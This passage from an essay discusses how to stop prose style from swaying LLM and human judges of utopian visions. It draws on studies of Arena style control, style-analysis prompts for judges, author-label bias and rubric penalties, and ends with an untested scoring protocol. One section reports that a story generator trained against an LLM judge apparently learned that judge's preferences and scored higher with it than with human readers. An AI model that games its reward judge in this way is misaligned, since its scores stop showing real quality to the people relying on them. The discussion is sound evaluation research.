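Language models also change meaning when nobody wants them to. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, reversed the meaning by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". On a measure of text similarity, the models' revisions differed more from the original essays than the students' own revisions did. Only part of that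 difference is a change of meaning, because the measure also responds to wording and the models were acting on an expert's comments on each essay. But in a vision of the future, an error like Claude Haiku's could give a council the power to overrule residents when the original gave that power to the residents.

Changes of meaning seem to be uncommon when the rewriting instructions stress meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators checked claims that models had polished after being told to preserve the meaning. They agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims had changed. Ji and colleagues found that removing the rhetoric from a research idea kept its substance in 95% of the cases their annotators checked. At that rate, two or three of 50 visions would lose something, and the organisers might not agree on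 which. The people who wrote the visions are better placed to notice, so an organiser could send each of them the plain version and accept factual corrections but not added rhetoric.

### Adjusting a ranking for style

LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Its ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two chatbots' strengths into a chance of winning, much as Elo does. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that started the site, describes how to take style out of these strengths by giving it a place of its own in the formula:

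P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)).

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths, each z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature of style, and each γ measures how much that feature affects the votes. A program finds the values of β and γ that best fit the votes. If a feature has the value a in one answer and b in the other, z is (a − b) / (a + b), rescaled to make the features comparable. The lyrical description of Ansel has 62 words and the plain one 46, so the difference in length is 16/108, or about 0.15, before rescaling. Because of the division, 20 extra words count for much more in a short text than in a long one.

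LMSYS controlled for length, headings, lists and bold type. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headings at 0.024 and bold type at 0.019. If each feature was rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival would win about 56% of the votes. The adjustment, called style control, moved GPT-4o mini down from 6th place to 11th, Grok-2 mini down from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus up from 16th to 10th. Arena still uses it, according to its *FAQ*. Contest organisers could apply it to their own votes with LMArena's free software package, *Arena-Rank*.

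An LLM can label style features that a program can't count. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used an LLM to label the tone of each answer on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Controlling for tone and emojis lowered the ranks of expressive chatbots such as Grok-3. An LLM could label visions as lyrical or plain in the same way.

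Style control goes wrong when style and substance occur together. LMSYS warns that longer answers may also be better ones, and its own figures show how one feature's effect can be attributed to another. The coefficient for lists is 0.111 when the formula leaves out length and only 0.031 when it includes length. Long visions usually specify more of their world, so controlling for length would penalise those that explain their institutions. Controlling for tone would be worse. Arena told its labelling model to ignore how cheerful the subject was and judge only the chatbot's manner. That is feasible when a chatbot explains a tax form, but a description of a happy town sounds cheerful largely because the town is happy, so adjusting for tone would also discount some of the town's happiness.

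A contest also has too few texts per entrant to separate the strength of an entry from the effect of its length. This is possible on Arena because each chatbot writes many answers of different lengths, but a contest entrant submits only one text. If a long vision keeps winning, the votes are almost as easily explained by voters liking long texts as by the vision describing a better world. To estimate γ, organisers would have to put several versions of the same visions to a vote. Even then, nobody could tell from word or heading counts that Hallin has no way to remove a Steward.

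### Asking the judge to ignore style

An organiser who uses an LLM judge could tell it to disregard the prose. Ji and colleagues tested this on SciStyleBench, along with two stronger corrections. In the simplest version, the judge had to consider the influence of style before scoring. In the other two, it also received an analysis that named the text's style, estimated how far the text departed from neutral writing, and advised the judge what not to reward. A general-purpose LLM wrote the analysis in one version, and the "extractor", a small model that Ji and colleagues had trained for the job, wrote it in the other.

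The table gives averages for the four general-purpose judges. A good judge has a low index and high rates. The win rate is measured with the worse idea written in persuasive prose.

| Correction | Style Bias Index (lower is better) | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Instruction to consider style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Analysis by a general LLM | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
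| Analysis by the trained extractor | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

The instruction alone hardly changed the averages, and it made some judges worse. With Qwen3.5-4B, the recognition rate fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and the win rate from 0.90 to 0.77, while style affected its scores more than before. The larger Qwen3.5-27B got better at recognising substance, from 0.46 to 0.73, but its style index also rose, from 0.28 to 0.46.

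The general LLM's analysis over-corrected. With Qwen3.5-4B as judge, the better idea beat the persuasive one every time, but the recognition rate dropped to 0.50. The judge apparently marked down anything the analysis called persuasive. This always picks the right text when the persuasive one is worse, but it would also score a wonderful world too low if it were beautifully described.

The trained extractor did best on all three measures. Ji and colleagues trained it on 2,000 examples to produce analyses that lead a judge to the same scores as an ideal analysis would. Its main benefit is that judges recognised substance more often. The average index fell slightly, but individual judges moved in opposite directions. The index fell from 0.98 to 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.64 to 0.38 for Qwen3.5-4B, but rose from 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The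 extractor seems to have learned from the same kinds of rewrite that appear in the test, so a contest for visions would probably need to train its own.

More general instructions to judges can also help. Soumik compared nine strategies and got the best results from a rubric with step-by-step reasoning, applied to each pair in both orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human raters by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. But closer agreement with people doesn't show that the judges became less sensitive to style.

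### Taking points off for purple prose

A rubric can also count overwriting as a fault. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to write stories, using an LLM judge's scores as the reward. The judge gave up to 100 points for six merits, such as character and pacing, and deducted up to 151 for ten faults. One fault was overwrought language, which the researchers added because models trained to display the merits had started to write purple prose.

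Two readers who didn't know which model had written each story preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's, with a win rate of 67.5% when ties count as half. They also complained that the trained model's language was heavy and full of jargon, and one found many of its puns too "try hard". Rajendhran and colleagues didn't train a version without the penalty for overwrought language, so the penalty's effect on the prose is unknown.

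The rubric also scored short stories too high because they contain fewer sentences in which to find faults, so Rajendhran and colleagues had to scale down the rewards for short texts. A rubric for visions would have the same problem, because a vision that never mentions government can't lose points for mistakes about it. A rubric that subtracts points for faults should therefore also subtract points for unanswered questions.

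Penalising overwrought prose still leaves the total dependent on style. A good world described in overwrought prose would lose to a mediocre one described in restrained prose, which is a mistake if the aim is to find the best world. Scoring the writing separately and leaving that score out of the total would be safer.

### Hiding the author and holding back raters

Ratings also depend on who readers think wrote the text. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote rival versions for 30 of the styles, and 556 people and 13 language models chose the version that matched each style better. Some saw no labels, some saw correct author labels, and some saw the labels swapped.

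| How often judges chose GPT-4's version | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Labelling the same text as human-written instead of AI-written raised its share by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among language models. The effect on the models persisted when the labels said only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", so it didn't depend on Queneau's fame.

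The models' reasons changed with the labels too. One of the styles bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. The models chose it 29% of the time under the true label and 64% of the time when it was labelled as written by a person. One model praised it for leaving out the letter throughout. People chose it less often under the human label, 18% of the time compared with 39% under the true one, although only about 30 people judged this style under each labelling. In a second experiment, 14 models judged texts written by all 14. When a model argued about rule-following under both labellings, the argument switched to favour the other text 30% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity.

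Contest organisers should remove names and avoid revealing whether a person or an AI wrote each entry. This won't help with a text as famous as "Machines of Loving Grace", and even rewriting entries hides their source only partly. In *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to tell whether the point in a sentence from a scientific review came from a human, an AI or both. After GPT-4o reduced the AI-written sentences to plain statements of their core claims, the detectors' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from about 90% to about 60%. The detectors may still have been helped partly by the contrast with the unchanged human-written sentences. But the ideas also differed, with 28.0% of human points relying on knowledge from outside the paper under review, compared with 2.7% of AI points.

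Developers who plan to train a generator on the ratings also need raters whose scores they never use for training. Rajendhran and colleagues trained with one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, and used other models and people for most of their tests. In Gemini 3 Flash's comparisons, the trained model scored 134 Elo points above the larger Qwen3.5-27B, which implies a win rate of about 68%. With the two human readers, its win rate was 51%. The comparison is rough because the humans read stories from different prompts than Gemini 3 Flash did, but one would expect this gap if the generator had learned its judge's preferences.

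Held-back raters lose their value once people act on their scores. A developer who tries ten generators and keeps the one these raters score highest is doing best-of-n selection on the held-back scores.

### Checks designed for visions

The methods above can limit the effect of style, but a judge also needs good questions about the world described. The discussion of *UtopiaBench* suggests several.

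If a vision includes dated events, as one commenter wanted, a judge could check who carries out each step and whether the earlier steps make it possible. The number of steps would be a poor measure of substance, because a generator can attach a date to anything. Estimating the chance of reaching the envisioned future by this route or a similar one is also fairer than estimating the chance of the exact timeline.

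The commenter who objected to requiring a route argued that people's capacity to make plans is growing, so it is reasonable to have ambitions that nobody yet knows how to achieve. Someone in 1750 could have made a good case for ending slavery without knowing which laws would do it, and a contest that required a timeline would have excluded that entry. But the commenter also said that "cure cancer" isn't a useful statement of ends, because it is hard to imagine a future that goes well in which people forget to do it. A vision without a route should therefore take a position on a choice that sensible people might get wrong. If organisers flag the entries that discuss a route, as someone in the thread suggested, they can score routes separately and leave that score blank, rather than zero, for entries that describe only a goal.

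A third commenter asked whether a world should be called a utopia if people are alive but controlled by a "locked-in Oversight Committee". An account of who holds power should therefore cover who can give the machines orders, who can remove those people, and what happens if they refuse to go.

Judges can also rate a society as if they didn't know which of its members they would be. They could list the kinds of people who live there, estimate how common each kind is and rate each life. If 90% of Hallin's people have lives worth 6 out of 7 and the other 10% have lives worth 1, the average is 5.5 and the minimum is 1. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people choosing from this standpoint would prioritise the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average, so it makes sense to report both numbers. But a reader of the Hallin passage who imagines being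 a random resident will probably imagine someone at the long table. It helps to start by listing people who must exist for the description to be true, such as whoever cleans the clinics and whoever lost the old quarrels.

An LLM judge could also rate each vision from several points of view, such as those of a devout farmer, a teenager who wants to leave and a rival of the Stewards. These ratings would be less independent than they look, since the same model's stylistic preferences would affect all of them. Soumik cites work in which adding perspectives amplified certain biases. The viewpoints are probably more useful for discovering complaints than for averaging scores.

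Finally, organisers can appoint a critic whose only task is to find what is missing. The critic works through a fixed list of questions and, for each one, either quotes the sentence that answers it or writes "not stated". The list has to be fixed because every text leaves out almost everything, so a critic with no limits could list many omissions in any of them. Organisers can test the critic by taking a complete vision, deleting the sentence about removing officials, and seeing whether the critic notices. They should also include some intact visions to check whether the critic reports gaps that aren't there.

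Entrants should then have a chance to reply. An entrant can write "Voters choose the Stewards every two years" in a few seconds, and the judges will then know which version of Hallin they are rating.

### A worked protocol for 50 visions

The protocol below combines these methods. It is an illustration that nobody has tested, and its thresholds are guesses.

Suppose a contest receives 50 visions and has 40 human readers and a few candidate LLM judges. The organisers remove the names, put each vision into the plain form and give it to the critic. Entrants get a week to correct the plain version and fill in the gaps. The organisers flag the visions that have no route and score routes separately. For the main score, each judge rates from 1 to 7 how good the world would be if they could be any of its members.

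Before using the LLM judges, the organisers test them on texts written for the purpose. They invent 40 pairs of worlds that differ in one important respect, such as whether voters or the existing Stewards choose new Stewards. They keep a pair only if at least nine of ten outside readers prefer the same world when shown just the bare facts. Then they write a plain and a lyrical version of each world, which makes four texts per pair and 160 in all. They measure a judge's response to style by comparing the two versions of one world, and its response to substance by comparing the two worlds in the same style.

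An LLM that rewrites a plain text lyrically will also change other things, such as fixing typos. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. The organisers would turn a plain draft into a lyrical version, turn that version back into plain prose, and compare the two rewrites:

style effect = average of J(lyrical rewrite) − J(plain rewrite of the lyrical rewrite).

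Both texts have been through the model, so the accidental changes should mostly cancel. This requires that they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they simply add to or subtract from the score. The first condition may not hold for visions, because a model is likely to invent scenes when it writes lyrically and cut them when it writes plainly, so someone has to check that the two versions contain the same facts.

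The judge scores each text in a separate conversation. The organisers then compute four numbers:

- D, the average score of the lyrical versions minus that of the plain versions of the same worlds
- G, the average score of the better worlds minus that of the worse worlds in the same style
- W₁, the number of pairs in which the better world in plain prose outscores the worse world in lyrical prose
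- W₂, the number of pairs in which the better world in lyrical prose outscores the worse world in plain prose

They disqualify a judge if W₁ or W₂ is below 32 out of 40, or if D is more than a quarter of G in either direction. A judge that picked at random would reach 32 on one of these counts about once in 11,000 attempts, while one that was right 90% of the time would reach it in about 98% of attempts. Here are four invented judges:

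| Judge | D | G | W₁ | W₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | +0.1 | 1.4 | 36 | 37 | Keep |
| Charmed | +0.9 | 1.0 | 22 | 39 | Disqualify |
| Flat | 0.0 | 0.1 | 21 | 21 | Disqualify |
| Severe | −0.8 | 1.1 | 39 | 25 | Disqualify |

The Charmed judge can tell good worlds from bad ones, but lyrical prose raises a bad world's score almost to that of a good one. The Flat judge gives nearly every text the same score. The Severe judge gives lower scores to lyrical prose, much as the over-corrected judges did in Ji and colleagues' experiment. It would have passed easily if the organisers had computed only W₁. Passing shows only that a judge recognises differences on which nearly everyone agrees.

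The human readers rate 25 texts each, for 1,000 ratings in total. Each vision gets ten ratings of its plain version and ten of its original, and no reader sees both versions of a vision. The organisers rank the visions by their plain-version ratings and report the surviving LLM judges' scores alongside.

The gap in average rating between the original and the plain version reflects both the original's appeal and anything the rewrite deleted. If ratings of one text have a standard deviation of one point, chance alone typically shifts this gap by about 0.45 points. A single vision's gap therefore means little unless it is at least about 0.9, and two or three of the 50 would probably be that large by chance. When a gap is that large, the organisers compare the two versions, restore any lost facts to the plain one and have new readers rate it. The average gap over all 50 visions is much more reliable,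 with a chance error of about 0.06 points.

Readers who took no part in the earlier rounds then rate the top ten. A close result may still depend on a few ratings. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing a tiny, carefully chosen fraction of the votes could change which chatbots came top on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). A contest with ten ratings per vision has far less data. The organisers could leave out each reader in turn and recalculate the ranking. If first place changes, they should announce joint winners.

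If someone later trains a generator on these scores, the organisers should test the judges again with new planted texts that imitate the generator's latest habits. Judges that weren't swayed by earlier habits, such as mentioning walnut trees, may still be swayed by new ones.
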